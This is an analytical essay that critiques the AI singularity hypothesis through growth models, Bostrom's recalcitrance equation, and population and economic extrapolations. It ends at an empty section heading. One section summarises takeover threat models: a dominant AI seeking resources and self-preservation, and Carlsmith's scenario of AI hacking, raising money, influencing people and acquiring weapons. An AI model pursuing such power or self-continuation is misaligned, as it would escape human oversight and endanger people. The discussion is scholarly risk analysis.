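# Arguments against the AI singularity hypothesis: hyperbolic growth, research productivity and Chalmers's proportionality thesis

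## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to improve themselves will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until they far exceed the human level and transform history. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Defenders expect this process to produce a rapid rise in machine intelligence, called an intelligence explosion.

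The idea of a singularity is older than the term, which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983, according to the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010). Writers have since used the term in several ways. Loosely, it means any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a strict sense, familiar from mathematics, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses it to mean an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite, and the singularity hypothesis is closest to this usage.

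Prominent defenders of the hypothesis include Chalmers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that its defenders assume far more growth than they have justified.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many authors date to 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good (1959) had already written, in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that an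 explosion would "clearly" occur once a good enough machine began designing a better one. In both versions, Good used an adverb where one would expect another premise to support the conclusion.

As Chalmers spells out the argument, a machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the machine itself, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of increasingly intelligent machines.

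Each machine could design a more intelligent one without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose that the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, the next is 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5 percent more intelligent again, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Chalmers himself gives these figures as one way the argument might fail. Intelligence in this series levels off about 21 percent above that of the original designers. The time between generations also matters, because growth need not be rapid if each step takes longer than the last, even if the gains hold up.

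Good needs a premise about the size and pace of the gains to get from "can design a better one" to "explosion". Chalmers supplies one in his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also defends the possibility of an explosion, opened a 2013 report with Good's paragraph and recast it as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment". At least some defenders therefore agree with the skeptics that Good's argument has this gap, but the two sides disagree about whether anyone has filled it.

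A smaller gap in the argument is that a machine may not design everything it can. Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will follow unless disaster, disinclination or active prevention stops intelligent systems from using their design abilities. Thorstad's argument does not depend on any of these three obstacles.

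### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

Thorstad divides the singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that the growth will end in a discontinuity in human history.

The singularity hypothesis claims that the general intelligence of artificial agents will undergo sustained growth through recursive self-improvement. Many models use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The hypothesis also claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity, a point beyond which the fate of humanity depends largely on artificial agents. Optimists imagine machines able to copy every living person into digital form, while pessimists imagine machines able to make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will.

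*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 essay by the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, sets the target for such machines at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. If the whole gain were in speed of thought, a machine at the upper figure could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Chalmers uses the word "superintelligence" only for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

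Nobody has a scale for measuring these sizes. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that no precise and objective measure of general intelligence extends far beyond the human range, so they use the common-sense notion. Chalmers points out that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with intuition.

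Defenders also disagree about speed. Chalmers allows decades for the step from slightly superhuman machines to superintelligence, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Loosemore and Goertzel would count even a century-long rise to 1,000 times the human level as an explosion of sorts. That rise requires only a constant growth rate of about 7 percent a year. Their version is therefore weaker than the hypothesis that Thorstad attacks, and it is undermined by doubts about whether intelligence can rise a thousandfold, but not by doubts about acceleration alone.

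### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion in this debate arises because writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims: that AI helps with AI research, that AI could do all of that research, that AI progress could speed up without any growth in outside inputs, and that AI capabilities will go to infinity in finite time.

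The weakest of these claims is that AI helps with AI research, and it is true. Most technologies arguably contribute to their own improvement, as when engineers use computers to design computers. But being able to help with parts of a job does not mean being able to do all of it. AI systems might write nearly all the code for an experiment and still depend on people to judge which experiments are worth running.

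Fully automating the research requires AI systems that can independently make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Laboratories might still keep their human researchers because of regulation or the slow spread of new methods. Good infers an intelligence explosion directly from full automation, which Cunningham and colleagues single out as a mistake. Automated researchers work on the same problems as human ones. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if experiments are delayed by scarce computing power, a fully automated laboratory can make slower progress every year.

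Good's argument requires self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware are fixed. This does not require full automation, because the definition holds the human workforce constant without reducing it to zero. Economists express the condition using elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. If the elasticity is 0.5, 1 percent more input produces 0.5 percent more output.

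The input is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. The output is the yearly improvement in that efficiency. Suppose efficiency is 100 units and improves by 10 units a year, a growth rate of 10 percent, and later reaches 200 units. With an elasticity of 1, the yearly improvement also doubles, to 20 units, and growth stays at 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the yearly improvement rises only to about 14 units, and growth slows to 7 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, it rises to about 28 units, and growth speeds up to 14 percent. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires an elasticity above 1. This elasticity has to include every way better algorithms affect the search for further ones, including through more capable AI researchers.

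Growth to infinity in finite time is a stronger claim than accelerating growth. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for it, which is narrower than the usual meaning. If a quantity's growth rate climbs from 10 percent a year toward a ceiling of 20 percent, its growth accelerates, but the quantity remains finite at every date. The acceleration may also be temporary. If software already runs at half of its maximum possible efficiency, AI systems can at most double that efficiency, however quickly they work. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. Defenders of the hypothesis do not need growth to be infinite. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out unlimited growth and argues only that intelligence might approach the physical limits, which he thinks lie well above human intelligence.

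The singularity hypothesis concerns *general* intelligence. AI systems could rapidly get better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, where success is often easy to check, without improving as quickly in the broad range of abilities that matter elsewhere. This acceleration would satisfy the elasticity condition for algorithms, but it would not be the growth in general intelligence that the hypothesis predicts.

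### What Thorstad grants, and what he disputes

Critics have more often attacked the hypothesis at an earlier point. Some deny that "general intelligence" names a single property, or that one can sensibly ascribe it to machines. Others, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, doubt that machines will reach the human level at all. Thorstad takes these concerns seriously but grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come meaningfully close to human intelligence. He asks for a clearer definition only when defenders claim enormous growth.

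Given this concession, very capable machines, even at the human level, would not refute his argument, because it concerns what happens to the rate of growth afterwards. He claims that an intelligence explosion is improbable on present evidence, not that it is physically impossible, and that its defenders carry the burden of proof. He gives five reasons: such an unusual claim about growth needs unusually strong evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, resources and physical laws limit growth, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power and other quantities that have driven recent progress.

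### Consequences for arguments about existential risk

The dispute matters most for the argument that AI threatens an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad traces the best-known version to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It begins with the singularity hypothesis that superintelligence will emerge within days, or at most within months or years. At that speed, a single project is likely to pull so far ahead of its rivals that it dominates the world, creating what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The argument adds that almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, and that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. These two premises suggest that the dominant system's goals may well conflict with human survival.

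In the original argument, rapid growth explains why one system would face no serious competitors and why it would have the extraordinary powers needed to impose its will. Other authors have built arguments for existential risk that don't rely on rapid growth. Thorstad welcomes these efforts but thinks they take on three burdens that the original argument did not have.

One task is to explain how AI systems could form a singleton if their rise is gradual. Bostrom acknowledges that a slower rise gives other projects more time to compete and people more time to learn and react.

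Another approach is to show that less powerful systems could cause a large enough catastrophe. Thorstad's example is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which relies on more ordinary abilities such as hacking, raising money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. This comparison is a strong argument about extinction. It is weaker against the concern that most people might survive but permanently lose control of their future, which could also count as an existential catastrophe.

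The remaining burden is to show that the danger is urgent. If it is far off, safety research on today's systems may be irrelevant to the systems that eventually matter, and later generations will be richer and better informed. But this applies only to arguments that place the danger far in the future. Machines could reach the human level soon and improve only slowly after that. In that case, the danger would still be urgent even if Thorstad is right to doubt an intelligence explosion.

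## How fast intelligence would have to grow

What separates an intelligence explosion from ordinary improvement is how the growth of intelligence responds to the level already reached. One equation covers most of the possibilities:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here, I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is the amount gained per unit of time, and k is a constant. The exponent p is the elasticity from the previous section, applied to intelligence instead of algorithmic efficiency. A system that is 1 percent more intelligent gains intelligence about p percent faster.

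### From linear to hyperbolic growth

If p is 0, the gains never change and growth is linear. As in the earlier example of algorithmic efficiency, the percentage growth rate falls when p is below 1, stays constant when p is 1, which is exponential growth, and rises when p is above 1. In that last case growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

For p = 2, the date takes two steps to derive. Rearranging the equation gives dI/I² = k·dt, and integrating from a starting level I₀ gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = k·t. Solving for I gives

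I = I₀ / (1 − k·I₀·t)

The denominator reaches zero, and I becomes infinite, at t = 1/(k·I₀). Since k·I₀ is the percentage growth rate at the start, the time needed is 1 divided by that rate. Intelligence that starts out growing at 10 percent a year doubles after 5 years, quadruples after 7.5 years, reaches eight times its initial level after 8.75 years and becomes infinite after 10. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For any other p above 1, the time needed is 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and the starting rate, so at p = 1.1 the same system would need 100 years.

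Logistic growth, the familiar S-curve, needs an extra term for a ceiling K:

dI/dt = k·I·(1 − I/K)

This is almost exactly exponential when I is far below the ceiling K. Growth slows as I approaches K and stops there. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a similar term can flatten hyperbolic growth, so a curve may follow a hyperbola closely for a long way before it levels off.

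Thorstad explains that a growth rate usually means a percentage but can also mean an absolute amount, so "accelerating growth" is ambiguous. If a quantity grows from 1 to 2 units and then from 2 to 4, its growth accelerates in absolute terms but stays constant in percentage terms. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense. Thorstad regards sustained exponential growth as a very strong assumption, but often too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. He concludes that most authors have something faster in mind, and that hyperbolic growth is the most common model.

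The threshold at p = 1 matters less than these labels suggest. A system that starts out growing at 10 percent a year becomes a thousand times more intelligent in about 100 years if p = 0.9, 69 years if p = 1, and 50 years if p = 1.1. Only the p = 1.1 curve ever reaches infinity, but the times to a thousandfold gain differ by at most a factor of about two. At p = 2, the same gain takes just under 10 years. The starting rate matters as much as the exponent. If the system starts out growing at 10 percent a month, all of these times are in months instead of years.

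The exponent also depends on how one measures intelligence, since exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms can remove acceleration, but Ord shows that it does not remove growth to infinity at a finite date, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit.

### Bostrom's model

Thorstad's main example of a hyperbolic model is the one that Bostrom published in 2014. It begins with a ratio:

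rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It comes from the system itself, the team that builds it and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes little. Bostrom calls the point where it starts to contribute more than everyone else combined the crossover.

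Recalcitrance can rise or fall along the way. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain.

His numerical example assumes that outside effort stays constant at some level c, and that this effort doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months. Regular doubling means that dI/dt = c·I. Since the effort is only c, recalcitrance must equal 1/I, which means that each further unit of intelligence gets cheaper as the system improves. Bostrom then lets the system add its own effort, which he sets equal to its intelligence:

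dI/dt = (c + I)·I

At the crossover the two efforts are equal, so I = c. If one measures intelligence in multiples of that level, the equation becomes

dI/dt = c·I·(1 + I)

with I = 1 at the start and c = ln 2 / 18 per month, or about 3.9 percent a month. Integrating gives ln(2I/(1 + I)) = c·t. Setting I = 2 gives the next doubling after 7.5 months. As I rises without limit, 2I/(1 + I) approaches 2, so intelligence becomes infinite when c·t = ln 2, which is at exactly 18 months. Both figures match Bostrom's.

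For a thousandfold gain, the formula gives 17.97 months, while Bostrom gives 17.9, apparently because he dropped a digit. The difference matters because the curve is so steep at this point. The gain at 17.9 months is only about 260-fold, and the rise from a thousandfold to infinity takes less than a day.

Bostrom offers the example as an illustration and says that its assumptions would fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. Growth explodes in the example because two feedbacks multiply each other. A more intelligent system puts in more effort, and each unit of effort also raises its intelligence by more. Bostrom shows that with constant recalcitrance, only the first feedback remains and growth is exponential. Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence, which cancels the extra effort and makes growth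 linear.

The table applies all three assumptions to Bostrom's own example, with the same outside effort and the same starting point at the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold gain | Infinite intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | never |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years | never |

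The three cases look nearly the same during the first doubling. An observer who watched the system for a year after the crossover would have trouble telling whether an explosion or two thousand years of steady progress lay ahead. The outcome depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes later.

Benthall complains that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, and Bostrom accepts that without them his equation is only qualitative. Bostrom does discuss the possibility of rising recalcitrance, although Benthall says he doesn't mention it. He expects the easiest improvements to come first in many cases, and argues that intelligence could still rise fast if recalcitrance increased slightly, as long as effort increased faster.

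Benthall's more substantial argument is that recalcitrance must rise for one central ability, prediction. He models a predictor that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by the rules of probability. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only until they reach the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior beliefs by thought alone, because any good reason to change them would have to come from data, and more data has to come from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system cannot undergo an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own algorithms.

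This shows that self-improvement on fixed hardware and data must eventually stop, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. A system whose methods are a thousand times slower than the best possible ones could improve a great deal before reaching Benthall's limit. His argument also doesn't cover a system that obtains more hardware and data, and he grants that the argument is not decisive.

### Has recalcitrance been falling?

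Bostrom's example requires recalcitrance to fall as 1/I. To support this, he supposes that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, a rate he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) combined with advances in software.

Thorstad denies that machine intelligence doubled on anything like this schedule, because intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He also denies that effort was constant, since the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

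The two objections differ greatly in strength. The eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for each *doubling*, whereas recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed for each additional *unit*. Over those 43 years, a doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. The effort per additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000, even though total research effort grew. If recalcitrance falls at the rate these two figures imply, it is roughly proportional to I^−0.8 instead of I^−1. Once the system supplies most of the effort, p is 1.8 instead of 2, and intelligence in the model still becomes infinite at a finite date.

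So the rise in research effort does not by itself defeat Bostrom's example, but the objection about measurement undermines it. If each doubling of hardware added only a fixed amount of intelligence, intelligence would have risen by equal steps while the effort behind each step grew eighteenfold, and recalcitrance would have risen as Thorstad says. Bostrom's extrapolation works only if something like the number of transistors can stand in for intelligence, and he gives no argument that it can.

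### Bostrom's other reasons

Bostrom bases most of his case on several ways in which recalcitrance might be low around the human level, rather than on this extrapolation. Thorstad argues that some of these are plausible developments that don't adequately support Bostrom's conclusion, and that the rest only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

One of the plausible developments is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a scanned human brain. Bostrom argues that the first emulation would be very hard to produce because it requires advanced scanning equipment, but that improving it afterwards would mostly involve software. Programmers could add neurons to some regions, simplify the model of each neuron, or scan other people with different talents. Thorstad accepts that the early improvements might come quickly, but he sees no reason to think they would be powerful or lasting enough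 to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to rise again after the easy improvements run out. A defender can answer that the easy improvements may be enough if they multiply one another, since three tenfold gains make a thousandfold gain. But nobody has built such an emulation, so the size of each gain is a guess.

Bostrom also imagines a system that reads as well as a ten-year-old child but at the speed of a computer. Within weeks it could absorb the whole Library of Congress and know far more than any human. Thorstad replies that humanity as a whole already has this knowledge, and that it has helped only to a limited extent. This reply is not fully convincing, because no single person has read the library, and one mind that held all of it might see connections that separate specialists miss. A more serious problem is that Bostrom's scenario requires a system that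 reaches the human level before it has absorbed the world's text. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the beginning, so little unread text is left to produce a sudden gain.

The argument from hardware is stronger. Bostrom says a project could run more copies of a human-level program, or run them faster, just by buying more computers. He thinks purchases alone might easily increase computing power by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and customized chips might add one or two more. Thorstad answers that decades of rapid hardware growth have not produced astronomical gains in intelligence, and that many experts expect this growth to slow.

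Defenders can reply that the past is a poor guide. Before programs could do a researcher's work, more hardware only made limited programs faster. Afterwards, more hardware would run more copies, adding researchers even if no single copy became more intelligent. This is a good reply to the historical part of Thorstad's argument, but it assumes that computing power is cheap and plentiful when the first such system appears. Bostrom concedes that the first system might instead come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, thought that developers had probably already used up the spare hardware and content, and that each could provide only a one-off gain anyway.

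Thorstad finds less substance in two of Bostrom's other suggestions. In the first, human-level AI is held back for years by a single missing insight, and finding it takes the system from below human level to far above it. In the second, a system has a specialized part and a general-purpose part. The general part improves unnoticed until its answers are better than the specialized part's, and then the whole system suddenly starts to improve at the general part's pace. Thorstad agrees that both are possible but says Bostrom gives no evidence that either will happen. Even if the second suggestion were true, it would not produce an explosion. In Bostrom's description, the general part improves at the same pace before and after the switch, so the system's performance would go from flat to steadily improving.

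Thorstad's list omits an argument that Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a very dull person and Einstein are close together, though people tend to see a vast distance between them. A machine that moves up this scale at a constant speed would seem stupid for a long time and then pass the whole human range in perhaps a month. This is a good reason to expect little warning, but it doesn't support acceleration, because the machine in the example never speeds up.

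None of these reasons supports the claim that recalcitrance keeps falling as intelligence rises by large factors. At most, they suggest that recalcitrance is low for a period near the human level and then rises. The commenter in the online discussion concluded that Bostrom's argument must depend on a huge increase in optimization power, which seems right. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies its own effort, growth is exponential. The dispute is then about how long each doubling takes, which cannot be determined from Bostrom's equation.

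### Does the hypothesis need hyperbolic growth?

Thorstad reads the singularity hypothesis as a claim about prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth, and he directs much of his criticism at the hyperbolic version. Hyperbolic growth is a fair reading of Bostrom's numerical example, but many defenders of the hypothesis don't need to assume it.

Bostrom's argument does not need hyperbolic growth. He says that under constant recalcitrance the doubling time might be as short as seconds if the improvements take place entirely in software. Even with p equal to exactly 1, a system that doubled every week would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Thorstad's figures of 350 years and twenty years therefore count only against slow exponential growth. However, Bostrom gives no evidence for such short doubling times, and he accepts that growth would take longer if it depended on building chips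 or factories.

Thorstad cites Chalmers as modelling an explosion with exponential growth, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last by at least the same proportion. If each gain is 10 percent, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations. That is 73 years if a generation takes a year, and about six years if it takes a month. If each generation also works 10 percent faster than its predecessor, it needs less time to design its successor. When the first generation takes a year, even an infinite number of later ones takes only ten more years in total, so intelligence becomes infinite after 11 years.

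The difference is the generation time, Ord's term for how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Ord argues that it determines whether growth can reach infinity. AI systems improve in steps, because each new version takes time to design, train and test. If a step never takes less than some minimum time, only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity. This holds even if each step multiplies intelligence by a larger factor than the last. The smooth equation dI/dt = k·I^p leaves out the generation time because it treats the feedback as instantaneous.

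Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He also doubts that anyone in the field believes the quantities in these models will become infinite. Modelers who use a hyperbola claim only that it fits some substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives.

A measure need not reach infinity even if its percentage growth rate rises without limit. Ord gives the example of one that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise a thousandfold in about a year but stay finite at every date, so its growth would not be hyperbolic, though many readers would take it to be.

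Ord finds it plausible that progress would be exponential while humans do the research, then speed up as AI systems take over and shorten the generation time. Once that time can fall no further, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually level off. No part of this path is a true hyperbola. Whether it amounts to an intelligence explosion depends on how much intelligence grows before it levels off.

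Defenders can therefore drop the claim that intelligence becomes infinite, and even the claim that p stays above 1, and argue only for a finite burst of growth. If machines go from human-level intelligence to a thousand times that within a few years, a later slowdown would not change anyone's fate. Cunningham and colleagues likewise say that self-sustaining acceleration would be notable even if it were temporary.

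### What "sustained" has to mean

Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He stresses that the hypothesis needs *sustained* growth, and he warns against extending past trends. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 extended a hyperbolic trend to an infinite population by 2026. United Nations projections from 2019 instead show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad says the sharply accelerating growth will end up having a relatively modest effect on the total.

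The example is less one-sided than Thorstad suggests. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the population was roughly proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with p = 2. Bostrom notes that the population has increased at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. Someone who had extended the early trend would have been wrong to predict an infinite population but right to predict a thousandfold increase. The effect looks modest only because Thorstad starts counting in 1900, near the end of the curve. A hyperbolic trend can hold over several orders of magnitude and then fail, and forecasters cannot tell from its shape when it will fail.

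The objection requires a definition of "sustained" that a finite burst could fail to meet. Let M be the multiple of human intelligence at which humanity's fate would come to depend on machines, and let T be the time machines would take to reach it under the hypothesis. Growth is sustained if it averages at least ln M / T over that period. At Loosemore and Goertzel's upper figure of a thousandfold, intelligence has to double about ten times. On average, that is a doubling every five weeks if T is one year, every year if T is ten years, and every ten years if T is a century.

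This condition does not restrict growth after M, which is consistent with Thorstad's statement that growth must continue *at least until* the discontinuity. He therefore has to show that growth would slow too much before the ten doublings are complete. Showing that growth must end is not enough, since every defender discussed here accepts that it will.

Suppose that intelligence starts at the human level and follows the logistic equation. A ceiling 10,000 times the human level delays the thousandfold gain by less than 2 percent compared with pure exponential growth, and a ceiling 2,000 times the human level delays it by 10 percent. If the ceiling is 500 times the human level, the thousandfold gain never happens. Showing that a ceiling exists therefore proves very little without an estimate of its height. Showing that difficulty rises likewise proves very little without an estimate of how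 much it rises. A fall in p from 1 to 0.9 stretches the earlier example from 69 years to about 100, while a fall to 0.5 stretches it to more than 600.

Defenders cannot simply assume the ten doublings either. A fast initial rate shows only that the first doubling or two would be quick, and those early doublings looked much alike in all three versions of Bostrom's example. Defenders need evidence about recalcitrance at levels of intelligence that nobody has observed. On the stronger claim, Ord similarly argues that, outside the simple equation, no one can tell from a finite stretch of data whether a process is heading for infinity.

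A defender could choose a smaller M. If machines ten times as intelligent as humans were enough to transform history, growth would have to last for just over three doublings, and Thorstad's objection would be much weaker. But the defender would then have to explain how machines with a much smaller advantage could take control of humanity's future, as Thorstad requires of arguments about less powerful systems.

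## How much evidence so fast a growth claim needs

Thorstad's first of five reasons for doubt is the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, the probability it deserves before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. Ten doublings of machine intelligence within a few years would be very unusual, so the claim that they will happen has a low prior probability. Defenders therefore need to show more than that sustained, very fast growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. Thorstad says they need to give "many excellent reasons", and that low confidence is appropriate until they do.

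This is correct as a point about probability. How much it proves depends on how low the prior is, and Thorstad doesn't give a number.

### The prior and the wording

Bayes's rule says how a prior should change in response to evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The table applies fairly strong evidence, with a ratio of 20, to three invented priors.

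| Prior probability | Probability after the evidence | Ratio needed to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 999 |
| 1 percent | 17 percent | 99 |
| 10 percent | 69 percent | 9 |

Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion if one initially thought the claim 10 percent likely and the other 0.1 percent.

Several weaker findings can together amount to extraordinary evidence if they are independent. Five such findings with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 1,024, enough to raise even the lowest prior in the table to 50 percent. Several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are not independent, because they all assume that better software or more hardware readily produces more intelligence. They would all fail if that assumption were wrong.

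The wording of the hypothesis matters as much as the evidence. Suppose that each doubling of intelligence has a 70 percent chance of being followed quickly enough by another. Three doublings in a row (an eightfold gain) then have a prior probability of 34 percent, and ten (roughly a thousandfold gain) have one of about 3 percent. For each claim, evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises these to 91 and 37 percent. The eightfold claim therefore needs fairly little evidence, while the thousandfold claim needs a lot. Skeptics and defenders can make the hypothesis look less or more plausible by choosing a stronger or weaker version of it.

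The 70 percent is also invented. Replacing it with an estimate requires a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases whose record supplies a starting probability. The two sides choose different reference classes.

### The population explosion that stopped

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, developed the 1960 population model that Thorstad cites. They collected two dozen estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted a hyperbolic curve to them. In the notation of the previous section, the exponent p was about 2.01. The curve missed the estimates by only about 7 percent on average. They explained the pattern by arguing that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its living conditions, whereas other species would merely compete for food.

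Their curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They named the day as Friday, 13 November, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes that as a sign that they were joking about the doomsday. For the start of 2024, the curve gave more than 60 billion people, while the real population was about 8 billion. The United Nations projection is around 11 billion by 2100, and at least one other forecast has the population peaking as early as 2062.

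According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. The curve required only 1.7 percent in 1968, so the forecast looked too cautious at the time. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby still published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *End of the world in 2026?* shows with newer data that total population fell clearly below the curve only around 2000. For about thirty years after growth began to slow, anyone who watched total population instead of its growth rate would have thought the explosive growth was continuing.

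The model probably failed because richer families chose to have fewer children, although *End of the world in 2026?* blames the model's neglect of finite resources. Until then, more people had produced more ideas, more ideas had raised output, and more output had led to more people. That last step stopped holding as the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, while most of the world was getting richer.

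This example supports the skeptic's case more strongly than Thorstad's use of it suggests. The forecast had a plausible mechanism and fit two thousand years of data very well, yet growth began to slow within a decade of its publication. The slowdown came from a change within the feedback loop rather than from a physical limit, so the forecast would have failed even if that limit had been proven to be far away.

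### Acceleration over the long run

Defenders can answer that growth had accelerated for a very long time before the failure. If growth rates have risen for most of human history, accelerating growth is not extraordinary in Thorstad's sense.

The classic evidence is Kremer's (1993) finding that population growth was roughly proportional to population over a million years. He tested whether growth between successive estimates depended on population size, and he stopped at 1960, just before fertility began to fall worldwide. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports values of p between 2.0 and 2.2, depending on the version of the test.

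The economist Robin Hanson (2000) read a similar record differently. He modelled estimates of world output over two million years as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before. The transitions between modes correspond to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He extrapolated from them to a further mode in which the economy would double in days. But this extrapolation rests on very few transitions, so the next mode could be much slower, or might never come.

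David Roodman, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, did the most careful statistical work. His data are estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product, s is the rate of reinvestment, and δ, usually negative, is depreciation. If B is above 0, growth accelerates, and p equals 1 + B. Earlier models added random errors to a fixed curve. In Roodman's model, each shock changes all later growth, so a plague might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

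Roodman interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could accelerate sharply or collapse. He does not believe that output will become infinite. To see how growth can accelerate, suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology as well makes the rise fourfold, to 4. If the economy then adds 4 units to each input, every input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and population grow at rates set outside the model.

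The probability of 1 in 10^69 assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman's own checks show that it is not quite right. When he fitted the model only to earlier data and used it to predict the next value, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. Since 1990, output has been near the bottom of the predicted range. Applying the same method to population moves the median explosion to 2175, and applying it to output per person puts the typical explosion before 6600 BC. With another economist's estimates of past output, which end in 2000, the median year is 2022.

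### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

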